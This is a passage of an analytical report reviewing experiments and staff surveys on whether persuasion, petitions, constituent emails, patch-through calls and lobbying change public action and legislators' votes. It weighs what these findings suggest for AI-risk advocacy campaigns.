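The largest effects come from conversations with AI systems. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in Britain. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance. Each participant talked by text to a current AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade the participant to sign a real petition without revealing this purpose. In the control group, it talked about something neutral, such as recycling.

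Everyone then had the chance to sign. Those who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a petition page and accept updates from the organisation behind it, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. Campaigns ask something similar of viewers who click a link. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026, which used a different set of persuasion strategies.

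One petition opposed facial recognition, but none was about the dangers of advanced AI. The closest was a petition about nuclear war in the first experiment. Nuclear war resembles AI risk in scale and in how little an individual can do about it. The other petitions ranged from child poverty to the treatment of pigs, and the results were fairly consistent across them. The researchers also reviewed other experiments on petition signing and found that their effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the studies varied widely.

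The second experiment compared eight strategies. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act, a modern version of the tetanus instructions, raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading people through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6 points. Letting the model combine every strategy had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, and giving people facts about the issue had the smallest, at 16.2. The best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points, so the choice of strategy mattered much less than having the conversation.

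In this comparison, the model argued for the cause and asked for the signature over several turns, and it could answer each person's objections, which a video can't do. The control group received only the request at the end. The result suggests that a persistent, responsive appeal gets many more signatures than a single bare request, but not that adding one sentence to the end of a video would raise signing by 20 points.

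### A rise in concern is not a rise in action

The conversations also raised people's support for the petitions, but the conditions that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

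Facts explain much of the difference. The conditions in which people said they had learned a lot usually changed opinions more, but they didn't produce more signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to the familiar distinction between persuading people and mobilising them. An argument can persuade a sceptic who still isn't ready to sign, while a supporter doesn't need more information, only a reason to act now.

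The experiments didn't find a link between opinion and action, but they don't rule one out. Fifteen conditions, or eight, are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also had such similar effects on signing that there was little variation for opinion to explain. And comparing conditions doesn't measure differences between individuals, so people who support a cause may still be far more likely to sign than those who don't.

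Even so, they are a problem for campaigns that test their videos by asking viewers how worried they are. A group that tries out eight scripts and keeps the one that raises concern most may not be keeping the one that prompts the most action. In the second experiment, the strategy that shifted opinion most produced the fewest signatures of any strategy tested. It still produced far more than the control conversation, so choosing it would have reduced the gain but not eliminated it. The tetanus experiment shows the same pattern more starkly, since greater fear improved attitudes but had no effect on vaccination.

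A group that wants to persuade people who have never thought about AI risk should keep measuring opinion, but one that wants people to send messages to legislators needs to count those messages. If the same video has to do both, its test audience should include some people who already agree, or the group will miss most of the effect on action.

### Whose money was it?

The climate megastudy measured giving by offering people $10 to divide between themselves and an environmental organisation. The control group gave $4.80 on average. The appeal to purity and two other messages each raised the average donation by about 70 cents, and no message clearly lowered it.

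The researchers provided the money and carried out only 100 people's choices. With more than 31,000 participants, each person's choice had about a one in 300 chance of counting, so the $10 was worth about 3 cents on average. People knew that the researchers would draw 100 names, though not necessarily how small their chances were. They also knew that the total pool would double if at least half of them gave $5 or more. It is much easier to be generous under these conditions than when giving one's own money.

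In the first AI experiment, participants in Britain could donate part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Those who had talked to the persuasive model gave 8 pence more on average, and 12 pence more when the bonuses were larger. They were also slightly more likely to click a button to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, but this effect was not statistically significant once the child poverty petition was excluded.

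Other choices in the same experiments show why a gift to one group may not increase charitable giving overall. Participants could let money go to the organisation behind the petition or redirect it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Persuasion made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep it, but most of the organisation's gain was money that GiveWell would otherwise have received. In the second experiment, participants chose whether 25 pence went to the organisation, GiveWell or neither, and persuasion raised the organisation's share of choices by 6.1 points.

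The gifts from people's own bonuses are better evidence of new money, because the participants gave up something they could have kept. But nobody checked whether they gave less to another cause that month. A researcher could test this by showing a fundraising video in randomly chosen postcodes, then comparing total donations to several charities there with those in the other postcodes. If the advertised charity gained £10,000 and the others lost £4,000, only £6,000 would be new money.

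This matters most for AI safety groups when they appeal to the same donors. A gift that would otherwise have gone to an animal shelter still increases funding for AI safety, even though it doesn't increase total giving to charity.

### The group that heard a warning and no request

Each of these experiments offered every group a chance to act. That makes sense for comparing messages, but isolating the effect of a call to action would require a comparison group that didn't receive one.

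| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | Not tested | Knot-tying video, neutral conversation |
| **Warning** | Not tested | Climate messages, persuasive conversation |

The experiments compare the two cells on the right, so none of them isolates the effect of the ask, which would require comparing the two cells in the bottom row.

In the climate megastudy's control group, 41% of people wrote to a representative about climate change after watching a video about knots. Far fewer Americans would do so in an ordinary quarter of an hour, so the request, together with a text box and a promise to deliver the result, must have produced nearly all of those letters. The best climate message added at most 6 points, so in that setting asking people to write had a much larger effect than informing them.

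The same may not hold for an online video, because the request came in a paid survey with nothing else on the page, and participants may have felt that answering was part of the job. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that awareness has to come first and that action follows naturally from it. Many people who act seem to need little more than an easy opportunity while they are paying attention.

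A campaign could run the missing test itself by having an advertising system show random viewers a video either with or without the request, with the same link under both versions. If 0.1% of viewers wrote without the request and 0.2% wrote with it, the campaign would need about 23,500 viewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those rates are invented, but that audience is small for online video, and the campaign already counts the messages. It would have to track people rather than clicks and make sure that few people saw both versions.

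### Paid participants and people who choose to watch

Goldwert and colleagues recruited people with a neutral description that didn't mention climate change and paid those who finished. Women made up 60% of the sample, and Hispanic people made up 9%, compared with 19.5% of the population, but this is probably a minor problem. They argue that random assignment still allows fair comparisons between messages, and that online panels are adequate for estimating effects. That is reasonable for people who have agreed to sit through a message, but viewers of a video haven't agreed to do so.

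Paid participants have to finish a study to get their money, so they reach the request to act, while a campaign's viewers can leave at any time. The shares of participants who wrote or signed in these studies therefore can't be used to forecast a campaign's conversion rate. Payment also makes participants more likely to attend to the message. The British participants talked to the AI model for seven minutes and were paid about £12 an hour.

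People who choose to watch a video about AI risk, however, are more interested in the subject than a random sample, and in the AI experiments existing supporters responded most with signatures. A request might therefore have a larger effect on each viewer who stays than it did on each paid participant.

Viewers may also resent being persuaded. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They varied whether the contact was meant to inform or to persuade, and whether it came from a person or an AI system. People judged openly persuasive contact as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and it lowered their trust in the organisation. They also judged contact from an AI system more harshly. Participants were reacting to a description rather than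 a real encounter, and a warning about extinction is already an attempt to persuade, even without a request. But the models' aim was concealed in the British experiments, and a campaign that discloses its aim may do less well.

Relative effects probably carry over from paid participants to viewers better than absolute ones. If a specific plan beats a vague appeal among paid participants, it has a fair chance of doing so among viewers, since both groups face the same obstacles once they have decided to act. The gains in signatures depend much more on getting people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues think exposure may be the main bottleneck. As a rough illustration, if a campaign invites 10,000 people to a conversation and 1% accept, a rise of 19.7 percentage points among those 100 people yields about 20 extra signatures.

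## Experiments on legislators: votes, replies and access

The climate megastudy ended when its researchers forwarded participants' letters to representatives. To test whether messages change what legislators do, researchers have to randomly choose which legislators hear from constituents and then record how all of them vote. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, did this with emails and later, working with Richard Cole, with phone calls. Both times, legislators who heard from constituents were more likely to support the bill.

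### Three emails about smoking

Bergan's email trial, published in 2009, took place during a campaign by Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted the state to make workplaces smoke-free. Magee describes the design in *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020). Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition set its email software to send supporters' messages to only one group. He then compared how the groups voted on two pivotal motions. In *Ask the expert* (2023), Bergan puts the increase in support at 20 percentage points.

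The campaign needed very few emails to do this, an average of three per legislator according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay from the effective altruism community. But New Hampshire has an unusually large legislature, with one House member for roughly every 3,300 residents, so three emails are about one for every 1,100 people. A member of Congress represents some 760,000 people, so the same share would be nearly 700 emails. Three emails would hardly stand out in a congressional office, though the trial doesn't show whether legislators respond to the number of emails or to the share of constituents who write.

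New Hampshire adopted a smoke-free law for restaurants and bars in 2007. By then, voters had replaced three state senators who opposed the law with three who supported it, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law is…*, and the Senate passed it by 17 votes to 7. Emails may have changed individual votes, but the trial doesn't show that they determined whether the law passed.

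### The Michigan phone calls

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested phone calls on Michigan's 148 state legislators. In 2011 a non-profit, the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, was campaigning for a bill that would require every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. The campaign used patch-through calls, in which a caller explains a bill to a constituent and then connects the constituent to the legislator's office. The calls went like this:

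1. A political consulting firm phoned a household. If a child answered, the caller asked for an adult, and if the person wasn't registered to vote, the caller asked for someone who was.
2. The caller told the story of Matt Epling, a middle school student who was assaulted by older students in a hazing and later ended his life.
3. The caller explained that Michigan only suggested that schools have a policy, so many had none, and that the bill would make one compulsory.
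4. The caller offered to connect the constituent to the legislator immediately and free of charge.
5. If the constituent agreed, the caller asked him or her to give a name and urge support for the bill, and then transferred the call.

The researchers sorted legislators by chamber, party, past votes on bullying and several other characteristics, so that the groups they compared would be alike. They then randomly assigned each legislator either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65, spread evenly over two weeks. Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill on the final vote than those in the control group.

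The experiments compare legislators by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how many constituents actually contacted them. A legislator with a target of 33 calls is counted in the 33-call group even if only 28 people agreed to be connected, and a New Hampshire legislator whose constituents all ignored the coalition's request is still counted as targeted. This keeps the comparison fair, because legislators whose constituents respond eagerly may have been friendlier to the bill from the start. The estimates therefore measure the effect of targeting a legislator, which is probably a little smaller than the effect of actually hearing from constituents. The distinction makes little difference in Michigan, where the firm came close to its targets and an analysis by actual calls gave similar results.

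Some of the alliance's partners also lobbied legislators directly, and at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill. Random assignment should have spread these efforts evenly across the experimental groups, so the 12 points are what the calls added to an existing campaign.

### How large the effects might really be

Both trials were small. Some simple arithmetic gives a rough 95% confidence interval for each, meaning a range of effects that the result is compatible with. The standard error of a difference between two groups is

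$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares who supported the bill in the treatment and control groups, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

If Bergan put 60 New Hampshire legislators in each group, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other voted for the bill, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points. If 74 Michigan legislators received calls and 74 didn't, with support at 86% and 74%, the interval would run from about −1 to 25 points. Bergan and Cole could narrow the Michigan interval by adjusting for party and voting record, and *Writing Your Representatives* reports that both trials found statistically significant effects. Even so, the true effect in Michigan could easily be a third of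 the estimate or nearly twice as large.

The true effect is probably smaller. In a trial of this size, an estimate must be around 12 points to be statistically significant. If calls really raised support by 5 points, most such trials would find no significant effect, and the few that did would overstate it by a factor of more than two. Significant results are also more likely to be published. The two trials are good evidence that messages from constituents can change votes, but estimates of what a vote costs that use 12 or 20 points should allow for those figures being too high.

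The trials also can't show whether emails work better than calls. The estimate for emails was larger, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and the two trials involved different bills in different states. Bergan had expected calls to do better. In his conclusion to the email trial, which Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints, he cited polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls and visits.

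### Whether the 65th call adds anything

Legislators with a target of 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those with a target of 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators rarely hear from constituents except on very prominent issues, so even a few calls may be enough.

This is plausible, but the trial was too small to establish it. If about 25 legislators were assigned to each target, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of around 20 points. If the last 43 calls had raised support by 10 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. The lowest target was 22 calls, so the trial did not test whether one call would work as well as 22.

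If Bergan is right, an AI campaign should try to get a few messages to every undecided legislator before it tries to get a thousand to any one of them. The national total of messages would then be a poor measure of success, because most could come from a few cities whose legislators already agree with the campaign.

The Michigan experiment provides little guidance about which legislators to target. Bergan and Cole checked whether ten characteristics, including seniority and the closeness of the last election, changed the effect of the calls. Only party seemed to make a difference, and that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

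### What the constituents had heard

Both trials are action comparisons in which the campaign left the control legislators alone, so neither shows what a request adds to a warning. The Michigan callers told people Matt Epling's story and made the request in the same call, and no group heard only the story. A few people might have phoned their legislator after hearing the story alone, but probably not many.

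A patch-through call is also a much stronger request than a link under a video. The caller waits for an answer and connects anyone who says yes to the legislator's office within moments, so the office hears a constituent's voice. The New Hampshire emails are closer to what AI campaigns' contact tools produce, but they were sent nearly two decades ago, before language models could write such messages.

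Both bills had also reached a vote, whereas many AI campaigns ask legislators to sign a statement or co-sponsor a bill that may never get that far. Neither trial tested requests like these. Legislators might be more likely to agree to them, since a signature changes no law, or less likely, since they can avoid signing without anyone noticing.

Trials of community organising have followed effects further, though the organising took far more work. Magee describes a trial in fifteen Minnesota and Wisconsin communities that aimed to reduce alcohol sales to young people. Over two and a half years, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents, and local police and alcohol merchants changed their practices. In a later trial in the Cherokee Nation, successful purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points. These campaigns put pressure on local institutions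 that residents dealt with in person, so they are better evidence of what a committed local group can do than of what a video can do.

### Is AI regulation like school bullying?

Few people followed the Michigan bill in the news, and the parties had no settled positions on it. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on more publicised and polarising issues. Legislators know little about what voters want on an obscure issue, so they learn something from even a few calls. On a prominent issue, they have already heard from voters, party leaders and donors. If the parties are also divided, a few calls can't make up for the political damage of voting the wrong way.

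AI regulation was partly like this in 2025. AI was constantly in the news, but few people were using the tools for writing to legislators about extinction, and the parties hadn't settled into opposing positions. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

By October 2026 campaigns were appealing to mass audiences, so a message about AI is much less likely to surprise legislators. It is less clear that the issue has become polarised. The Sanders–Casar bill comes from the left, but a prohibition also has supporters outside the left.

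The Michigan result probably applies best to a technical state AI bill that few voters have heard of, and worst to a national ban on superintelligence. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to oppose a ban, and a legislator who supported one would have to defend that choice for years. Messages might still have an effect, but 12 points would be a very optimistic estimate of it.

A trial on a more prominent issue would help. According to an article on an LSE blog, a field experiment with People's Vote UK, a group that opposed Brexit, tested whether emails could get supporters to lobby their legislators, but not whether the lobbying changed what the legislators did.

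### When a lobbyist delivers the message

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) provides the main evidence against large effects, though it tested a different kind of message. It reports four experiments run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators facts about bills already under consideration, and the researchers recorded which legislators publicly supported the bills.

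In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him, and the researchers recorded whether legislators co-sponsored the bills he discussed. In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and then the president of a trade association sent legislators information about higher education funding, mostly by email, and asked them to tweet their support.

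| Experiment | Support in control group | Support in lobbied group | Adjusted difference, with approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: co-sponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| 2: tweeting about college funding | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| 3: the same, a year later | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| 4: tweeting about student aid | 0% | 0% | 0 |

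None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and the intervals rule out effects anywhere near 12 points. In the second and third experiments, the control group also received an email asking for a tweet, so those two tested whether information adds anything to a request. Campaigners need to know whether a request to their audience adds anything to information. Only the fourth experiment compared the whole appeal with no contact, and nobody in either group tweeted.

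A member of the legislature's staff gave the same information about veterans' bills to another group of legislators. These legislators co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills, compared with 16.3% in the control group, and Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But by chance, the staff member's group had more of the popular bills. Adjusting for that reduces the gain to 4 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to 10. An earlier experiment with the same staff member found a gain of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more likely.

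These results are consistent with Bergan's, because legislators learn about a policy from a lobbyist's briefing and about a voter from a constituent's call. Camp and colleagues cite another experiment, by Yan, that compared the two more directly. Calls from an interest group's staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. They also cite Grose and colleagues, who found that lobbyists could change legislators' positions by taking the legislators' staff out to dinner, but not by meeting the staff in the capitol.

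The null results are a bigger problem for AI campaigns that brief legislators than for those that mobilise constituents. Such briefings might still do better than the lobbying that was tested. The lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely finished, and legislators could already guess what a college would say about college funding. Many legislators have never heard a careful argument about superintelligence, so they have more to learn from one.

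Camp and colleagues also raise a problem for every result in this field. Parties, journalists, lobbyists and constituents all try to influence the same votes, and they can't all have large, consistent and independent effects, so legislators must be ignoring most appeals most of the time. This is another reason to expect a new trial of constituent calls to find an effect of less than 12 points.

### Telling legislators what voters think

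A campaign can also send legislators the results of a survey of their constituents. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, asked 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

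Like Bergan's trials, this one measured real votes. But a survey reports what everyone thinks, including people who would never write, so it can move a legislator in either direction. A survey helps an AI campaign only where most voters already agree with the campaign. Constituents who respond to a campaign's request almost always support its position, so their messages are more useful to the campaign than a survey, but give the legislator less information about what voters think.

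The estimate depends on legislators not sharing the survey results with each other. If a legislator who received the results discussed them with a colleague in the control group, both might change their votes, and the comparison would miss part of the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment because the original analysis hadn't allowed for this. The same problem affects Bergan's trials, since legislators who receive calls about bullying may well mention them to colleagues.

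Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to respond to public opinion and can do so when they have good information. But *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports another field experiment in which most state legislators didn't care about learning what the public thought. Both could be right if legislators use information they are given but don't seek it out. In that case, a campaign with a favourable poll should break it down by district and deliver it shortly before a vote.

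Even a large effect on individual votes may not change whether a bill passes. In that special session, a tax rebate passed by 51 votes to 16 in the House and 36 to 2 in the Senate, according to Vote Smart's roll-call records. To defeat it, a campaign would have had to change at least 18 votes in the House or 17 in the Senate.

### Who gets a meeting, and with whom

Volunteers may find it easier to get a meeting if the office knows they give money. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group emailed 191 House offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of its members. All the attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the group called them "local campaign donors" in its emails to a random third of the offices and "local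 constituents" in the rest. It didn't say to whom they had donated. It followed up only once with offices that didn't reply.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
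| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Supposed donors were no more likely than supposed constituents to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The numbers are small. Five offices offered supposed donors a meeting with the member of Congress, and three offered one to supposed constituents. The result is firmer for senior officials in general. Twelve offices offered donors a meeting with one, compared with seven for constituents, even though only half as many offices were told about donors as about constituents.

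The second column is the relevant one for most AI volunteers. Constituents who sent two short emails got a meeting at more than 40% of offices, nearly always with a junior aide. It is unclear what those meetings achieved. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and some of them had never answered the request.

Constituents do have a better chance of getting access than strangers. Magee describes a laboratory experiment in which 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled in a mock diary. They favoured requests from constituents, but it made no significant difference whether a request was connected to a political action committee, a body that donates to campaigns.

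Legislators may also be more likely to respond to a meeting request if they know that constituents are active on the issue. For *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener sent state legislators meeting requests from a women's advocacy group. Women were twice as likely as men to respond to a simple request, but signalling that constituents were mobilised doubled men's likelihood of responding. If this holds for AI, many emails from constituents could help a campaign get briefings with legislators, even if the emails didn't change votes directly.

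### What a reply is worth

Replies are the easiest response to measure and the least informative. In Kreps and Kriner's 2020 experiment, legislators' offices answered about one email in six, and they answered emails written by students about 2 percentage points more often than those written by GPT-3. The experiment sent enough emails that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Assuming that half the emails came from each source and that replies were independent, the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 3 points. Offices therefore treated the two kinds of email almost alike. The experiment had no group of legislators who received no emails, and it didn't record votes, so it doesn't show that either kind changed anyone's mind.

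Legislators are much more willing to reply when someone needs practical help. In an experiment that Magee describes, Butler and Broockman emailed state legislators to ask how to register to vote. They got replies to 60.5% of the emails signed with a typically white name and 55.3% of those signed with a typically Black one. The studies were about a decade apart and differed in other ways, but a gap of more than 40 points suggests that offices give much lower priority to answering opinions than to solving problems. The difference between the names also shows that a reply can depend on who seems to be writing.

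Many replies avoid the question. When the lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' experiments wrote about student aid, several offices sent form emails that thanked them for sharing their views and praised education but took no position. A campaign that counts replies as successes would count these emails too.

Legislators also judge messages partly by whether they agree with them. Bergan and two colleagues asked elected local officials to assess an imaginary constituent who had emailed about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email thought its author understood the issue less well, was less sincere and less representative, held the view less strongly, and was more likely to have sent a form letter. When the email summarised and cited a study, they gave its author more credit for understanding the issue and didn't rate the author lower on anything else. Claiming only to have read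 a lot about the subject helped less. The officials were rating an invented person, and a better rating doesn't mean they would vote differently, but a campaign can easily add a citation to its draft.

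## Surveys of legislative staff and of the public

The voting trials recorded which legislators heard from constituents and how they voted, but not what happened in their offices in between. Surveys of legislative staff describe some of that, and they cover Congress, whereas the voting trials all took place in state legislatures. However, staff surveys and public polls about AI are both limited because they record only what people say.

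### What an office does with a message

Abernathy (2015), in *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, gathered answers from staff in 107 offices of the US House of Representatives in 2013 and 2014. Most were legislative correspondents, the junior aides who handle the mail. Each office organises the work as it likes, but a message usually goes through these steps:

1. The office checks that the sender lives in the district. About three-quarters of the offices have a web form that asks for a zip code first and turns away outsiders.
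2. Software logs emails automatically and can group those that share much of their text, so an aide can spot a form campaign with little effort. Staff have to enter phone calls by hand, and about a fifth of offices don't record them.
3. An aide labels the message by issue and, in about two-thirds of offices, by the position the writer takes.
4. The aide chooses a standard reply or drafts a new one, which senior staff may have to approve.
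5. Someone summarises the mail for colleagues. *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2015 study in which 66% of offices compiled such a report weekly and 8% never did.

LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?* reports that members of Congress see only a small portion of their mail. Most messages can therefore reach them only as part of a summary. If an office doesn't record positions, 200 emails for an AI bill and 200 against it can't be told apart in the database unless someone reopens them. Only about half the offices note when a message is unusually good, so a careful letter may count for no more than a form letter.

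Petitions can fare worse when they lack full addresses. Staff complained to Abernathy about groups that deliver petitions or stacks of postcards without them, because the office can't tell which signers live in the district and so doesn't record them. Team Human's page asks for a postcode but no street address, so House offices might never record its signatures, although a long list could still attract press coverage.

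Offices most often estimated that they received 1,000 contacts in an average week. Twenty-two offices estimated fewer than 500, and 18 estimated 2,000 or more. Eight could expect at least 5,000 in a busy week. *How congressional offices process constituent communication* reports staff estimates that at least 66% of incoming messages are form emails.

Abernathy cites a count of 109 million letters and emails to House offices in 2004, up from 23 million in 1995. The 2004 count works out to about 4,800 per office per week, nearly five times what staff typically reported a decade later. Mail is unlikely to have fallen that much, so the two figures probably measure different things. A campaign that relied on the larger figure would underestimate how much its own messages stand out.

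### What staff say would sway an undecided member

The Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a non-profit that trains congressional offices and advocacy groups, has surveyed congressional staff repeatedly. Its *Communicating with Congress* (2011) reports a survey of 260 staff from late 2010. Of these, 194 senior managers and people who handle mail rated how much various kinds of contact with the Washington office might influence their member if the member had not "arrived at a firm decision on an issue". *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports answers to the same question from about 190 staff in 2015.

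| Kind of contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" influence, 2010 | Either answer, 2010 | Either answer, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% | 97% | 94% |
| Contact from a constituent who represents others | 36% | 60% | 96% | 94% |
| Individual postal letter | 20% | 70% | 90% | 88% |
| Individual email | 19% | 69% | 88% | 92% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% | 86% | 84% |
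| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% | 51% | 56% |

The "a lot" column separates the kinds of contact much better than the last two columns, where nearly everything looks influential. In the "a lot" column, constituents' visits rank far above anything a person can do from home. Campaigners often quote the figure of about 90% for personal emails, but a lobbyist's visit scores almost as high on that measure.

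CMF says that identical form email campaigns are becoming less effective, but the table doesn't show such a decline, because the rise from 51% to 56% is within the margin of error. Staff's view of personal letters changed more. Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* reports that in 2004, 44% of staff expected an individual letter to have a lot of influence, compared with 3% for a form letter. By 2010, the share for individual letters had fallen to 20%. Some of the fall could come from a different mix of respondents, but it suggests that personal letters aren't a fixed standard for judging form letters.

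In 2010, 53% of surveyed staff also agreed that most campaigns of identical messages go out without the constituent's knowledge or approval. An AI safety campaign might reduce this suspicion by having senders confirm their message and add a sentence of their own.

AI campaigns will find it harder to supply what staff want in a message. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Congressional Management Foundation, 2017) reports that 91% of staff in the 2015 survey said it would help to know how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9% often received that information. One House aide told the foundation, "My boss rarely acts if there isn't an impact on his district." Extinction would affect every district equally, so a constituent has little local to say about it. The personal stories that 79% of staff want are also scarce, since superintelligence hasn't yet harmed anyone. A writer could still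 describe a local employer, a data centre or their own work with AI systems, but that risks making the message about jobs or electricity.

### How few messages might be enough

Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* describes another CMF report, *#SocialCongress 2015*, as showing that relatively few constituents can get an office's attention. Fitch and colleagues report that in the 2014 survey behind it, 78% of staff said social media posts from "multiple constituents affiliated with a specific group or cause" would have at least some influence on an undecided member. That wording doesn't specify how many constituents "multiple" means.

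A few dozen people writing personal emails could well stand out. If an office receives 1,000 messages in a week and two-thirds are form letters, 50 personal emails on one subject would be about a seventh of the remaining messages. If the 50 emails were spread over six months, they would be less than one in a hundred of the non-form messages, and an aide might not connect them. A campaign that has 50 willing writers in a district should therefore probably ask them all to write within the same two weeks.

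However, getting through may only mean that an aide looks up the bill. The office would then have noticed, which is the third step in the chain from a video to a decision, but that would not make the fourth step more likely.

### Staff who say mail changes little

Other surveys are much less encouraging. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* describes a survey of staff in 26 congressional offices. Staff used mail for two things: keeping a rough count of opinion and writing replies. They logged messages in forms such as "Pro/Con H.R. X", and junior staff described most messages as poorly informed, badly timed or unrelated to the member's work. The article concludes that such contact "rarely influences policy". Staff can at least log a message that names a live bill under that bill, but they have no obvious place to log a general plea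 to prevent extinction.

The survey was small, and staff who handle hundreds of emails a week may be poor judges of the few that matter. Its results are also more compatible with CMF's than they seem, because CMF asked what might influence an undecided member, while this survey covered what offices do with mail in general. On most issues, the member has already decided or has no decision to make.

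Abernathy instead compared how offices managed their mail with how their members behaved. If members learn what voters want from their mail, those whose offices record it carefully should understand their districts better and vote more in line with them. Abernathy found neither. Members whose offices used the information in their mail did get their bills further through Congress, but that could be because well-run offices are good at both.

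The null results are weaker evidence against writing to legislators than they appear to be, because they compare ways of handling mail, not amounts of it. They would be compatible with every office learning something from a sudden rise in messages. Careful attention to mail might even mislead a member, because people who write differ from people who don't. Abernathy cites research by Miler, who found that legislators' perceptions of their districts were skewed towards constituents who contact the office or give money. This helps campaigns, because a vocal minority can seem larger than it is. In a later article, *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy writes that contacts do inform representatives' views of their districts, and that how far they do so depends on an office's systems.

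### Whose account to believe

Staff have good reasons to say that constituents matter, since voters expect to hear it and few people want to admit that they spend their days answering mail that nobody uses. CMF's surveys were anonymous, which protected staff from their employers, but staff could still have wanted to think well of their own work. CMF also teaches groups how to influence Congress, and its 2005 report had funding from Capitol Advantage, whose founder described himself to HispanicAd as a maker of online advocacy tools. But the report gave form messages a low rating, which was against the sponsor's interest, so the funding probably didn't dictate the results.

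Lobbyists have the opposite incentive, because clients pay them in the belief that a professional's meeting achieves more than a voter's letter. Some lobbyists, though, lead groups that also organise letters from voters. Dan Danner, who headed a small-business lobby, called the growth of grassroots advocacy one of the biggest changes of his career, according to Fitch and colleagues, but his organisation had members to mobilise.

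Staff praise personal messages but not form emails, which is some evidence that they aren't just flattering constituents, who send both. But form emails make up most of their workload, so staff also have a selfish reason to discourage them. The gap between personal and form messages could therefore reflect either honest answers or self-interest.

Staff claims about donors can be checked against how offices behave. CMF left campaign contributions out of its surveys, partly because official staff are supposed to stay out of campaign work. In a focus group, it asked whether someone who gives $1,000 has more influence than someone who speaks at a town hall meeting. A chief of staff answered that it depended on who made the better argument, and others nodded. Yet when Kalla and Broockman varied only whether a group described its members as donors, the supposed donors met more senior people. Their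 experiment measured access, not influence, so the chief of staff may have been right, but the result gives some reason to discount what staff say about their own impartiality.

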